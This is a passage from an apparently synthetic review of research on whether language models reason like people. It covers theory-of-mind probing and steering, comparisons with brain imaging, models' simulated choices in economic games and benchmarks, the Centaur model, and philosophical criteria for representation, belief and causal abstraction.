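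That choice depends on a different set of directions at the end of the question, which the researchers call a "router". Suppose the model is about to say that the cup is red, and they insert the router component from a text in which someone believes that a hat is green. The model now answers "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be. It never answers "green", so the inserted component determines whose version the model reports but does not carry the colour itself.

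Trained directions can produce the patching illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, in which an intervention works through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. To guard against this, Steele and colleagues removed the router directions from otherwise normal runs. In OLMo 2 7B, accuracy on belief questions fell from 96 percent to zero, while removing random directions made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the directions mediate the model's normal answers, at least for these short texts.

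In these accounts, the model stores the possible answers separately from the signal that selects one, and this signal acts at the end of the prompt. The accounts differ on the signal's form. Sahin and colleagues could push the answer either way by adding or subtracting one set of directions. Steele and colleagues found nearly perpendicular routers for belief and reality, and argue that these are not two settings of one switch.

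The difference may come from the tasks. In the texts about Anna, the question indicates whether to report a belief or a fact. In Alice's story, the question is always about her, and the model has to work out from the story whether she knows about the move. A model could need both a router for the question and a divergence signal for the story. Both groups studied a version of Qwen 2.5 14B, so a direct test would be to remove the belief router while the model reads Alice's story and see whether the divergence signal still affects its answer.

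### Conclusions from a belief probe alone

Much of the machinery the model uses for stories like Alice's also works on the photograph and code prompts, where no one's belief is involved. A researcher who trained a probe only on the stories would have missed this overlap. The probe would probably have separated false from true beliefs accurately, and steering the same heads would have changed the answers. The researcher could reasonably have concluded that the model represents other people's beliefs, and might have called these heads a theory-of-mind module.

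A probe can also mislead researchers about where a model uses a distinction. Steele and colleagues trained one on activations at the colour word, and it distinguished believed colours from real ones perfectly in almost every layer. This is unsurprising, because "Anna believes" or "In reality" comes earlier in the text. But the value slot at that word controlled answers about both beliefs and facts, so the slot did not use the distinction the probe had detected.

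The same control would be useful in simulations. If a probe seems to detect an investor's mistaken belief about a banker, a researcher could test it on an old notice describing the banker's former policy. If the probe responds just as strongly to the notice, it may be detecting outdated information of any kind.

### Behaviour beyond a single false belief

Retrieving what a character last saw is only part of theory of mind. People also combine beliefs with desires and costs to predict actions, and they infer beliefs and desires from actions. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o makes these predictions and inferences coherently, in the same way across different situations, and consistently with each other.

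In one task, a character named Jason can take fruit from a nearby box or from a basket 50 steps away. GPT-4o had to predict his choice from what he believed each contained and which fruit he liked. Its predictions agreed best with a model that combined beliefs, desires and effort. A second task had the same logical structure, but the character chose between a film starting in 5 minutes and one starting in 90. If GPT-4o used one abstract model of behaviour, its predictions for matching cases should have been almost the same, but their correlation was only 0.48. The correlation was 0.78 when GPT-4o inferred beliefs from actions and 0.18 when it inferred desires.

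The low correlation for predicted actions is not conclusive, because a sensible person might walk 50 steps for a favourite fruit but not wait almost an hour and a half longer for a favourite kind of film. The consistency test avoids this problem because it compares answers within one task. If GPT-4o inferred from Jason's choice that he liked apples, it should have predicted the same choice when told that he liked apples, but it often did not. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks a theory of mind, but they tested a version from May 2024, so the result may not apply to current models.

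Even simple false-belief stories can be difficult for small models. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 192 passages to 41 open-weight models. In one, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge either while he is out or while he is there. The researchers compared the probabilities of "garage" and "fridge" as the next word after "David thinks the wine is in the". Only 14 models were reliably sensitive to whether the character knew about the move. The best model reached 74.5 percent accuracy, compared with 82.7 percent for people. Larger models generally did better, but several with about 70 billion parameters were still less accurate than people.

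Both people and models also gave the original location more often after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after "David looks for the wine in the". This effect in people was near the middle of the range for the models. But whether the character knew about the move affected people's answers much more than any model's. Trott and colleagues therefore argue that patterns in language could account for the effect of "thinks", but not for people's full sensitivity to what a character knows. Their sample excluded the strongest closed models, so their results do not establish a limit on what a system trained on language can learn.

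Qwen answered 97 percent of the false-belief questions correctly on the stories that Sahin and colleagues used to test attention. The mechanism they describe therefore works on simple, regular stories, but it may not work on more complicated ones. They cite work by Melanie Sclar and colleagues in which Llama 3.1 70B got none of a set of deliberately difficult stories right and GPT-4o got 9 percent right.

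A model's statements about its own mind are a poor guide to its theory-of-mind abilities. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) weakened the effect of safety training in three small models. The models then attributed more consciousness and agency to themselves, and more of a mind to chatbots and animals, but their scores on three theory-of-mind benchmarks did not change significantly. Consistent with this, instruction training in Llama 3 8B moved the internal direction for attributing minds to non-human things away from the safety direction, but left the angle between the safety and theory-of-mind directions almost unchanged on average.

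Accuracy on one benchmark fell by about 4 percentage points (p = 0.063), which is not statistically significant but could still reflect a small effect. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports a change of only 0.2 points on the same benchmark after a similar intervention, which makes a real decline less likely. A model that denies having a mind may therefore still be able to track what a simulated person knows.

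### Comparison with the human brain

Brain imaging seems to give a different result for people. The right temporoparietal junction, an area towards the back of the brain, usually responds more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs. *Taking common ground into account*, a 2018 imaging study, found this difference in the junction on both sides of the brain, as well as in the precuneus and the medial prefrontal cortex. Many researchers interpret the stronger response in the right junction as evidence of a system specialised for reasoning about minds.

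Others dispute this, because the area also responds when something unexpected draws a person's attention. *An evaluation of neurocognitive models of theory of mind* points out that people have to turn their attention away from what is true now to answer a question about either a belief or an old photograph. If the area only redirected attention, it should respond equally to both, so its stronger response to beliefs is evidence against that explanation.

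The two functions may also belong to neighbouring areas. Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009), in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, used high-resolution imaging to test whether blurred measurements had made the regions appear to overlap, and concluded that they are distinct. But a later meta-analysis, described in *Unveiling the Role of Theory of Mind*, found that the front part of the right temporo-parietal junction may contribute to both functions, while the back part seems to be specific to theory of mind.

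In *Prefrontal and Temporo-Parietal Involvement in Taking Others' Perspective*, Costa, Torriero and colleagues (2008) used magnetic pulses to disrupt right prefrontal and temporoparietal areas in 11 people, which interfered with their performance on false-belief stories. This provides causal evidence, which imaging alone cannot, that people need these areas to understand false beliefs. But the sample was small, and the same areas may also be needed for reasoning about photographs.

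A closer human counterpart to Qwen's divergence heads may be on the left side of the brain. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking*, a 2013 meta-analysis, found that parts of the left temporoparietal junction respond both to false-belief tasks and to tasks about what someone else can see. It found no such overlap on the right. The researchers propose that the left side processes differences between perspectives in general, which would resemble a signal for divergence. However, the 2018 study found that the left side also responds more to beliefs than to photographs.

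The contrast between people and Qwen also depends on how each was studied. Imaging studies usually subtract the response to photograph stories from the response to belief stories, which removes whatever the two tasks share. Sahin and colleagues mostly measured similarity and transfer, which emphasise what the tasks share. People could therefore have a general mechanism for outdated information that the subtraction hides, and Qwen could have some belief-specific heads despite the correlation of 0.76. A fairer comparison would subtract each head's effect in photograph stories from its effect in belief stories, then test whether the heads with the largest differences respond to beliefs in new stories.

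## Comparing simulated choices with human choices

A model can represent social concepts in detail and still not choose as people do. In the dictator game, people give away about 28 percent of the money, according to a 2011 meta-analysis by Christoph Engel, whereas Llama 3.1 8B and many other models give about half. Giving the models personas does not reliably make their choices more like people's. Training a model on human choices makes it much better at predicting them, but the process it uses may still differ from the one people use to choose.

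Before he studied activations, Ma compared models' choices with people's in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (2024). He assigned different personas to several families of models and had them play versions of the dictator game. A human-like persona did not make a model give as people do, and how closely the models matched people varied between models and prompts without a clear pattern. Ma concluded that the models fail to capture the internal processes of human decision-making. Choices alone can't establish that, because a model could weigh the two players' payoffs as people do but care more about equality.

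### One split, many weightings

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, tried to estimate how much models care about equality. They used a formula based on the work of the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. If a player gives away a share p of the pot, the value of the outcome to that player is

v(p) = (1 − p) − α × max(1 − 2p, 0) − β × max(2p − 1, 0)

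The first term is the share the player keeps. The number α measures dislike of being ahead, and β measures dislike of being behind. (Fehr and Schmidt use the two letters the other way round.)

For gifts below half, the formula simplifies to (1 − α) + (2α − 1)p. If α is above 0.5, the value rises with every extra dollar given until the split is equal, then falls. A player with an α of 0.6 and one with an α of 3 therefore both give exactly half, while a player with an α below 0.5 gives nothing. No value of α makes 28 percent the single best gift. That average could arise if 56 percent of players gave half and the rest gave nothing, or if people's choices varied at random.

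Cook and colleagues added random variation of strength λ and estimated all three numbers for nine open-weight models. Converted from logarithms, α was between 1.5 and 3.7 in eight of them and 0.17 in Llama 4 Maverick, compared with about 0.4 in a meta-analysis of human experiments. They could not estimate α for a tenth model, Gemma 3, because it always gave nothing.

But offers in a dictator game cannot determine all three of α, β and λ. The probability of each offer depends only on how steeply the value rises before the equal split, (2α − 1)/λ, and how steeply it falls after it, (1 + 2β)/λ, both relative to the noise. Many combinations of α, β and λ produce the same two slopes. The first row below contains the published estimates for Microsoft's Phi 4, and the values in the other two rows predict exactly the same offers.

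| Noise (λ) | Dislike of being ahead (α) | Dislike of being behind (β) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 1.48 | 1.82 |
| 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

The human estimates are 0.42 for α and 0.49 for β. In every row, α is above 0.5, so within this formula Phi 4's choices show a stronger aversion to being ahead than the average person's. This would still be true if the human estimates used Fehr and Schmidt's lettering and had to be swapped. The size of the difference is unknown, and the aversion to being behind could be stronger or weaker in Phi 4's choices than in people's.

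Cook and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can fit almost any behaviour in this game. Their job-search task is a harder test, because no degree of patience justifies accepting a permanent wage below the unemployment benefit. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted such a wage.

### Framing and personas

Small changes in the prompt's perspective had large effects on some models. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 1 percent of the pot when it advised the giver and 16 percent when the prompt addressed it as the giver. It offered 44 percent when the prompt described the game in the third person and then assigned the model the giver's role. The size of the pot made no meaningful difference.

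Some models seem to have confused the dictator game with the ultimatum game. In this dictator game, the recipient can refuse, but the giver then keeps the whole pot. Yet Phi 4's justification for offering 40 percent was partly that people commonly accept such offers, and Gemma 3's justification for a minimal offer was that it expected the other player to accept something rather than nothing. If these justifications reflect how the models chose, neither offer is a good measure of altruism.

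Cook and colleagues also disguised the game as a currency trade. A trader can offer an institutional buyer a discount, and if the buyer refuses, the trader gets the full price. The payoffs are the same as before, but both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero. Cook and colleagues think the disguise works partly by steering models away from what they have read about famous experiments. But people might not offer such a buyer a discount either, so only human data on the same prompt could show whether the models' response is unusual.

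A control vector (the paper's term for a steering vector) also moved offers towards zero or half, much as steering changed generosity in other experiments. Personas had less effect. Differences among 60 personas explained about 65 percent of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but no more than 6 percent in any of the six other models tested. The small effect in those six models may be realistic, since people's age and occupation may also be weak predictors of how much they give. But researchers who rely on personas to create human-like variety would get little of it from these models.

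### A common scale for 20 datasets

Models might match people unusually poorly in the dictator game. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of decisions by combining 20 datasets, from moral dilemmas to economic choices. It compares the predictions of 45 models with the distribution of answers in groups of people. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one that gives every option the same probability scores 0. For example, if 70 percent of a group answers "yes" to a yes/no question, an even guess is off by 20 points. A model that predicts 60 percent is off by 10, so it scores about 50.

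The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, and scores rose with model size, so current models may well do better. More reasoning before the answer did not improve scores.

Instruction training improved predictions on questions where most people agree but made them worse where people are divided. According to Hu and colleagues, this is because the training helps models follow the task but also concentrates their predictions on too few answers. Hsu and colleagues found that larger models exaggerated the correlations between traits.

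In SimBench, instruct models forecast what percentage of a group will choose each option, such as 30 percent for option A and 70 percent for option B. This does not test whether the models themselves choose like people. A model could make good forecasts because it knows a lot about public opinion. Consistent with this, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

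### Limits of scale

Larger models may forecast some kinds of human choices better, but not all. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested 85 models that shared an architecture and a training corpus but differed in size and training compute. More compute steadily improved predictions of survey answers, choices in psychology experiments and changes in people's lives over time. Differences in compute explained 85 to 97 percent of the variance in the models' errors.

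At least a third of the psychology experiments, however, looked unlikely to benefit from scale alone. These included choices between risky options and a game in which the options' rewards are related, so players can generalise from one option to another. Ziems and colleagues then fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on human choices. Larger models did not do significantly better on four of the five hardest tasks, including these two. They did do significantly better on two easier tasks with the same training.

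Ziems and colleagues conclude that scale alone seems insufficient where human heuristics differ from those of models. They also mention that the result for risk may arise because a person's attitude to risk can change from one session to the next. No model can predict variation that is truly random. Measuring how well people's earlier choices predict their later ones would show how much models could still improve. The result is also weak evidence about the largest current models, which have far more parameters and additional training.

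Scaling up models may improve simulations of some populations more than others. General benchmark scores explained 60 percent of the differences in how well models matched survey answers from Canada, but only 6 percent for Pakistan. This relationship tended to be stronger for places that appeared more often in a sample of the training text.

### Choices that change over time

A model's first choice can match people's even when its later choices don't. In repeated public goods games, people usually contribute about half of their money at first and less in later rounds. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found that contributions from Qwen 2.5 models of every size stayed flat or rose. Some settings made the spread of choices more human-like, but none reproduced the decline. The models also kept cooperating in a round that the prompt identified as the last,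 when there was no future cooperation to protect.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated and real changes of opinion person by person. In the study, 391 people in the UK rated their views on three topics, including universal basic income, on a five-point scale, then read three Reddit comments on each topic and rated their views again. Six models simulated each participant's second rating from the same comments, the participant's initial view and a persona based on demographic and personality data.

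After correction for multiple tests, five of the six models showed no significant bias toward higher or lower ratings than humans gave. But errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, so GPT-5 Mini's average rating was only 0.01 points from the human average even though its typical error for an individual was 0.82 points. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest typical error, at 0.64 points.

The models also changed their views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Their rankings of how convincing the comments were barely correlated with people's rankings. A useful baseline would be to predict that each person keeps their initial view. Its average error would equal the average size of the change in people's views, and a model that can't beat it has not predicted the effect of the comments.

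When the models had to generate the initial views themselves, all six produced significantly biased final views. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) reports a similar problem with initial beliefs. Models that reason before answering tended to rate these beliefs too low, while other models tended to rate them too high. In simulations with several rounds, errors in one round become the starting point for the next, which Pohl and colleagues call "simulation drift".

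Removing demographics and personality from the personas had no consistent effect in the three models tested. These traits also predicted little of the change in people's views, so the lack of a consistent effect may not mean that the models failed to use helpful information.

### Social class and a maths test

The effect of a persona can also depend on the task. Suresh (2025), in *Two-Faced Social Agents*, gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 personas from different social classes. The models' answers to questions about risk, college choice and spending a windfall differed by the persona's class. But on 28 maths questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, GPT-5 and Gemini answered everything correctly with every persona.

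Claude reversed the pattern found in people, getting 95.0 percent right as working-class or poor personas and 91.1 percent as wealthy ones. The difference was not statistically significant among the first 15 personas, but a replication with 45 found a significant difference in the same direction. Suresh suggests that Claude's training to avoid stereotypes may have overcorrected.

Suresh interprets the uniform scores as a collapse of the roles under pressure to be correct. But perfect scores can't show differences between personas, and the model can't infer from a persona's income which questions that person would get wrong. Suresh also found that GPT-5's written solutions barely differed by class. He compared the text rather than the activations, so a probe might still recover the persona's class while the model solves an equation. Class would then be decodable but have no effect on the answer.

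### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a model on people's choices instead of relying on personas. Their model, Centaur, is Llama 3.1 70B with added weights equal to 0.15 percent of the original number. The training data, Psych-101, contain 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. Each text in the data describes one participant's whole session. Training adjusted the added weights to make the participant's choices more probable and ignored errors on the rest of the text.

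Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on the 10 percent of participants they had kept out of training. They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and a collection of specialised cognitive models 0.56. These scores correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 64, 56 and 57 percent for the choices people made. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

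Centaur also predicted choices in experiments that were not in its training data. One replaced a familiar story about spaceships with a story about magic carpets, and another added a third option to a two-option game. On logical reasoning, a domain that Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out, it did better than Llama.

The comparison with cognitive models favours Centaur in one way, because only Centaur could adapt to individual participants. Each cognitive model used a single set of parameters for everyone, so it assigned a cautious participant and a reckless one the same learning rate and tendency to explore. Centaur's prompt included the participant's earlier choices, so its predictions could reflect that person's habits. Part of Centaur's advantage may come from this flexibility rather than from a better account of how people approach the task.

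In a stricter test, Binz and colleagues let Centaur play without human choices to follow, so that its mistakes could accumulate. In a game that rewards exploration, it averaged 54.1 points, and people averaged 52.8. In another game, its simulated players showed a mix of learning strategies similar to that of human participants.

### Centaur's activations and brain data

Binz and colleagues also report that Centaur's activations became more aligned with human brain activity. They used brain scans of 94 people playing the two-step task, a game in which players learn which sequences of choices lead to rewards. For each person and brain region, they fitted a regression to predict the region's activity from the model's activations before each choice and after feedback. They used two blocks of the scan for fitting and the third for testing. Centaur's activations gave better predictions than Llama's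 at every layer tested, even though its training included no brain data.

In a second analysis, five people read 1,000 short sentences in a scanner. Centaur's advantage over Llama was only 0.007 in correlation when the researchers pooled the layers (p = 0.045), and it was not significant at any single layer. They mainly wanted to check whether training on choices had damaged the model's existing match with brain activity, and the result is stronger evidence that it did not than that it improved the match.

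"Alignment" here means that a regression can predict one set of measurements from the other. The regression is a probe with brain activity as its target, so it has a probe's usual limits. In the two-step task, both the brain and the model have to register the latest reward and prepare the next choice. Training on human choices probably makes this information easier to read from Centaur's activations, which would improve the predictions even if Centaur and the brain compute the choice differently. Adding rewards, choices and other known task variables to the regression would show whether the activations predict anything that those variables don't. The activations predicted brain activity better than a conventional cognitive model did, but they also contain many more numbers, which may explain part of the advantage.

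### Objections to Centaur

Several critics argue that Centaur predicts choices without modelling the thinking behind them. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the prompts for the four tasks where Centaur did best. It still beat the cognitive models on all four, both without the instructions and with a false instruction to always choose J. When the prompt contained only the participant's past choices, it beat them on two of the four.

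The false instruction is the weakest evidence for this argument, because the rest of the prompt shows a participant who does not always choose J, so a good predictor should ignore the instruction. The result with only past choices is stronger evidence, because Centaur could beat a cognitive model without a description of the task. Still, Centaur did significantly worse under all three changes than with the original prompts, so it does use the information that Liu and Ding removed.

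Xie and Zhu reached a similar conclusion in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. They attribute much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in successive choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. Without the choice history, Centaur did worse than cognitive models on some tasks. A high score that depends on these patterns is weak evidence about how people respond to rewards or instructions, although using them is not an error in itself, since people do have such habits.

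*Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that Centaur lacks basic human limits. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, gives examples in Kritik Bakış's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a repost of a 2025 news report. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and it could produce reaction times of one millisecond. The digit example shows how a model can fit the results of ordinary experiments, where the lists are short, and fail badly outside them.

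The same critics argue that predicting behaviour successfully does not explain it. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition". He notes that Binz and colleagues first presented it as a unified model of human cognition but softened the claim in the published version. That version leaves translating Centaur into a unified theory to future research.

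Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Binz and colleagues had not answered its questions about Liu and Ding's study by publication. Their original paper partly answers the objection about explanation, because it shows that Centaur helped them improve an explanation, although it did not supply one. In one experiment, people chose between two products with ratings from four experts of different reliability. The first explanation, generated by a language model, was that people count positive ratings and use the best expert only to break ties. Binz and colleagues then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not, and found that in these cases people had followed a better expert against the majority. A revised rule that combined the two considerations was simple enough to interpret and fitted the data as well as Centaur did (71.7 against 72.5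 on a measure where lower is better).

### Using choices and activations together

Choices in further experiments can rule out some mechanisms that one experiment leaves open. If the recipient in a $100 dictator game gets only 25 cents of every dollar given, the formula with α and β predicts different gifts from players who would both give $50 in the ordinary game. A player with an α of 0.6 gives nothing, because giving is worthwhile only if α exceeds 0.8. A player with an α of 3 gives $80, which leaves the giver and the recipient with $20 each. A model that only repeats the customary split still gives $50.

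Researchers can then use activations to learn how a model produces the new answer. If its gift changes from $50 to $80, they could look for a component that tracks the gap between the two payoffs. If the change depends on that component, holding it at its value from the ordinary game should keep the gift near $50.

The human data determine what we can conclude about people from such a mechanism. A complete account of why Llama 3.1 8B gives nearly half would explain a choice much more generous than the human average. That account might also apply to people who split money equally, but testing this would require data on how they respond when the price of giving changes.

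Centaur already matches human choices closely, and its activations could help researchers determine why. Binz and colleagues suggest examining the model with sparse autoencoders. Researchers could look for features that encode the latest reward and features that encode the participant's past choices, then replace each group's activations with those from a session in which that information differs. If Centaur's predictions depend mainly on past choices, even in tasks where people respond strongly to rewards, that would support Xie and Zhu's explanation.

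## When internal structure is evidence of human-like reasoning

For the purposes of simulation, a model reasons as people do if it reaches its choices through similar steps from similar information. It doesn't need feelings or anything like a brain. Experiments on activations bear on this claim only through a longer argument. For a model that plays the investor in the trust game, the argument might run:

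1. A probe can decode how far the investor trusts the banker.
2. The directions for trust, risk and generosity have angles that resemble the correlations in human data.
3. Adding the trust direction makes the model send more money.
4. Therefore, the model decides how much to send by a process like a person's.

The first three statements can all be true when the conclusion is false.

### How each step can fail

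Decoding trust requires a probe that responds to trust and not to something that accompanies it. If all the trustworthy bankers in the training prompts have long repayment records and all the untrustworthy ones have short records, the probe could score well by detecting the length of the record.

A geometric match is evidence of human-like reasoning only if the geometry affects the choice. A program could store people's similarity ratings for the concepts, arrange its vectors to fit those ratings exactly, and then pick an amount at random. Its geometry would match the human data perfectly, but we would learn nothing from this about how the program chooses.

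Steering supports the conclusion only if trust also affects the choice in normal runs. Suppose the prompt mentions that an earlier investor sent $40, and the model normally copies this amount. A strong push along the trust direction might raise the amount to $70, even though trust doesn't affect the amount without the push.

Even if trust mediates the normal choice, it may do so differently than in people. A person who trusts the banker sends money because they expect some of it back. A model might send more only because trust and generous payments go together in stories. The two would behave alike in most trust games. But suppose a trustworthy banker warns that the payment system is faulty and any money sent will be lost. The person would believe the warning and send nothing, whereas such a model would still send more to this banker than to an untrustworthy one.

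The argument is therefore an inference to the best explanation, and its strength depends on how many other explanations the evidence rules out.

### Criteria for representation

Philosophers have proposed stricter standards for the early steps of this argument. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for when a set of activations represents a property, each with a test:

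- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property. The test is whether a probe can predict it on new inputs.
- **Use:** the model uses this information for its task. The test is to reduce the information, leave information about other properties unchanged, and check whether the output gets worse.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can be wrong about the property. The test is to correct an apparent error and check whether the output improves.

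The last criterion, misrepresentation, separates representation from correlation. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke without a fire isn't a mistake. Harding gives the example of a language model that judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. If the model has misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb, changing the activation to encode a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has a nearly identical information condition but drops misrepresentation, on the grounds that representing or misrepresenting something doesn't explain success or failure by itself.

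Harding's tests require a measure of how good the output is, which the dictator game doesn't provide. If removing information about the recipient lowers a gift from $50 to $20, the game has no standard by which the smaller gift is worse. A researcher could use closeness to human gifts as the measure, but the result would then depend on the population chosen for comparison. Output is easier to assess in games where the player tries to earn points.

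### Criteria for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four requirements for a representation to count as belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer. Accuracy alone is not sufficient, because other properties can coincide with truth in a dataset. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier tested probes that were more than 80 percent accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent.

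Coherence means that a model's beliefs fit together logically and stay the same when a statement is rephrased. A model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should also believe the dog is to the left of the cup. Uniformity means that one way of decoding beliefs works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. This requirement is partly practical, since researchers can't use a probe to discover beliefs in a new area if each area needs its own probe.

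Use means that the representation guides the output as a belief should. For example, a model might recommend an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. If a researcher shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true towards false, the model should become more likely to recommend something else, such as a newspaper.

### Applying the criteria to a belief about an opponent

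The repeated matrix games in Sobotka and colleagues' study are a good test case because each game has a true opponent strategy and a payoff that measures success. Their probes meet the accuracy requirement because they recover the opponent's strategy better than the models' own verbal estimates do.

Coherence is harder to establish. The probe's last step forces the decoded probabilities of A and B to add up to 100 percent, so their sum is not evidence of coherence. A more informative test would be to present the same history as a table and as a paragraph and compare the two estimates for each game. The drift from Bayesian updating shows some incoherence over time, but Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs have to be coherent over time.

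Sobotka and colleagues trained a separate probe for each hidden fact, so they left uniformity largely untested. They argue that accuracy should be the main criterion in games, where the right answer is known, because the other requirements mostly make up for not knowing it. This is a good reason to trust the probe's estimates. But comparing an estimate with the right answer shows only that the estimate is correct, not that the model treats it as a belief about the opponent.

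The evidence that the models use the information the probe decodes is mixed. Steering along the probe's direction often shifted choices in the expected direction, but the models made poor use of the decoded information (the belief-action gap). To apply Harding's test, a researcher would remove the information about the opponent, leave the payoff table intact and see whether the model earns less. A researcher could test for misrepresentation by selecting games in which the decoded estimate is wrong, correcting it inside the model and checking whether the model earns more.

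The decoded estimate is belief-like to some degree by these standards, but it could meet all of them without being human-like. For example, a poker program that calculates exact probabilities for every hidden card and acts on them would have accurate, coherent and useful beliefs, but people don't play poker that way.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

A more ambitious approach, causal abstraction, compares the model with a whole algorithm. For the trust game, the algorithm might estimate whether the banker will return money, then send money only if the estimate is yes. Researchers train a map from the model's activations to the algorithm's variables. They then patch the estimate from one run into another and check whether the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

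This seems to be just what a claim about human-like reasoning needs, since the algorithm could come from a psychological theory. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the map, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the same task. Their proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
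- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

An invented example shows why the result holds. A model gives $50 in response to prompt A and nothing in response to prompt B. A researcher claims that it computes guilt, which is high for A and low for B, and gives money when guilt is high. An unrestricted map can act as a codebook that translates A's activation as "prompt A, high guilt" and B's as "prompt B, low guilt". The researcher changes B's translation to "prompt B, high guilt" and converts it back into an activation. No normal run produces this combination, so the codebook can assign it any unused activation that makes the model give $50. The model then gives $50, as the researcher predicted, and the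 test would also succeed if "guilt" were replaced with "envy".

Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. In their task, a text introduces two friends, such as Juana and Kristi, who find a mango, and the model has to complete "Kristi gave it to" with the other friend's name. They tested an algorithm that first checks the order of the names. With a flexible map, the algorithm matched small language models perfectly even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task, because the map had learned to do the task itself.

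A perfect match between a model and a theory of human choice is not evidence for the theory if any mapping between them is allowed, because a rival theory would match just as well.

### Justifying a restriction

The obvious reply is to restrict the map, most simply to linear functions, so that the theorem no longer applies. In the experiments with names, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's performance as the model trained.

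Harding gives a better reason than convenience for restricting probes. A probe should be a plausible stand-in for how the model's later layers could read the information. For example, later layers can't look up a memorised label for each training example, so a probe that does this is a poor stand-in. Sobotka and colleagues make a similar case for linear probes. Every component that reads the residual stream starts by applying a linear function to it (apart from a rescaling step), so the model could also recover what a linear probe recovers.

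This shows that linear probes are not too powerful, but they could still be too weak, because later layers apply nonlinear functions and could use information that a linear probe misses. A linear map can also learn part of a task, and Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model. They lean towards the linear view in this experiment but say they can't justify that intuition formally.

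Testing the map on new content is a useful safeguard, whatever the map's form. When Sutter and colleagues tested a learned map on names absent from its training data, its accuracy was low. The theorem doesn't undermine the false-belief studies described earlier, because they used linear interventions, but directions learned by training still need to be tested on new content.

### The model's belief or the character's

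If a probe detects a belief while Llama is prompted to play a 40-year-old woman, the belief could be Llama's or the character's.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) distinguish the simulator, which is the language model together with the program that samples its words, from the characters it produces. They describe a dialogue agent as "role-play all the way down" and hold that the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, though a character can appear to have them.

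In a game of 20 questions, a person asks the model to think of an object and then asks questions to guess what it is. At the end, the model names an object that fits its earlier answers. If the person regenerates this last reply, the model may name a different object that also fits, so it had not settled on an object at the start.

A simulated investor's reasons may be equally unsettled. Suppose the investor sends $50 and a researcher regenerates its explanation ten times. If it cites expected profit in six replies and kindness in four, the preceding text did not determine which reason it would give. The researcher shouldn't report either as the motive without checking what influenced the $50. Models that reason in writing can avoid this problem by recording an object or a motive before they answer, a possibility that Shanahan and colleagues mention.

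Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, is more willing to speak of beliefs. He argues that users of a language model interact with a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires that is tied to the memory of one conversation. On this view, a simulated investor's distrust belongs to one conversation, and the same model can simulate a trusting investor in another.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) ran an experiment on the difference between model and character. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin, and used probes to measure whether the model represented statements as true. The false statements included some that the persona would have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and others on the same topics that the persona would have rejected.

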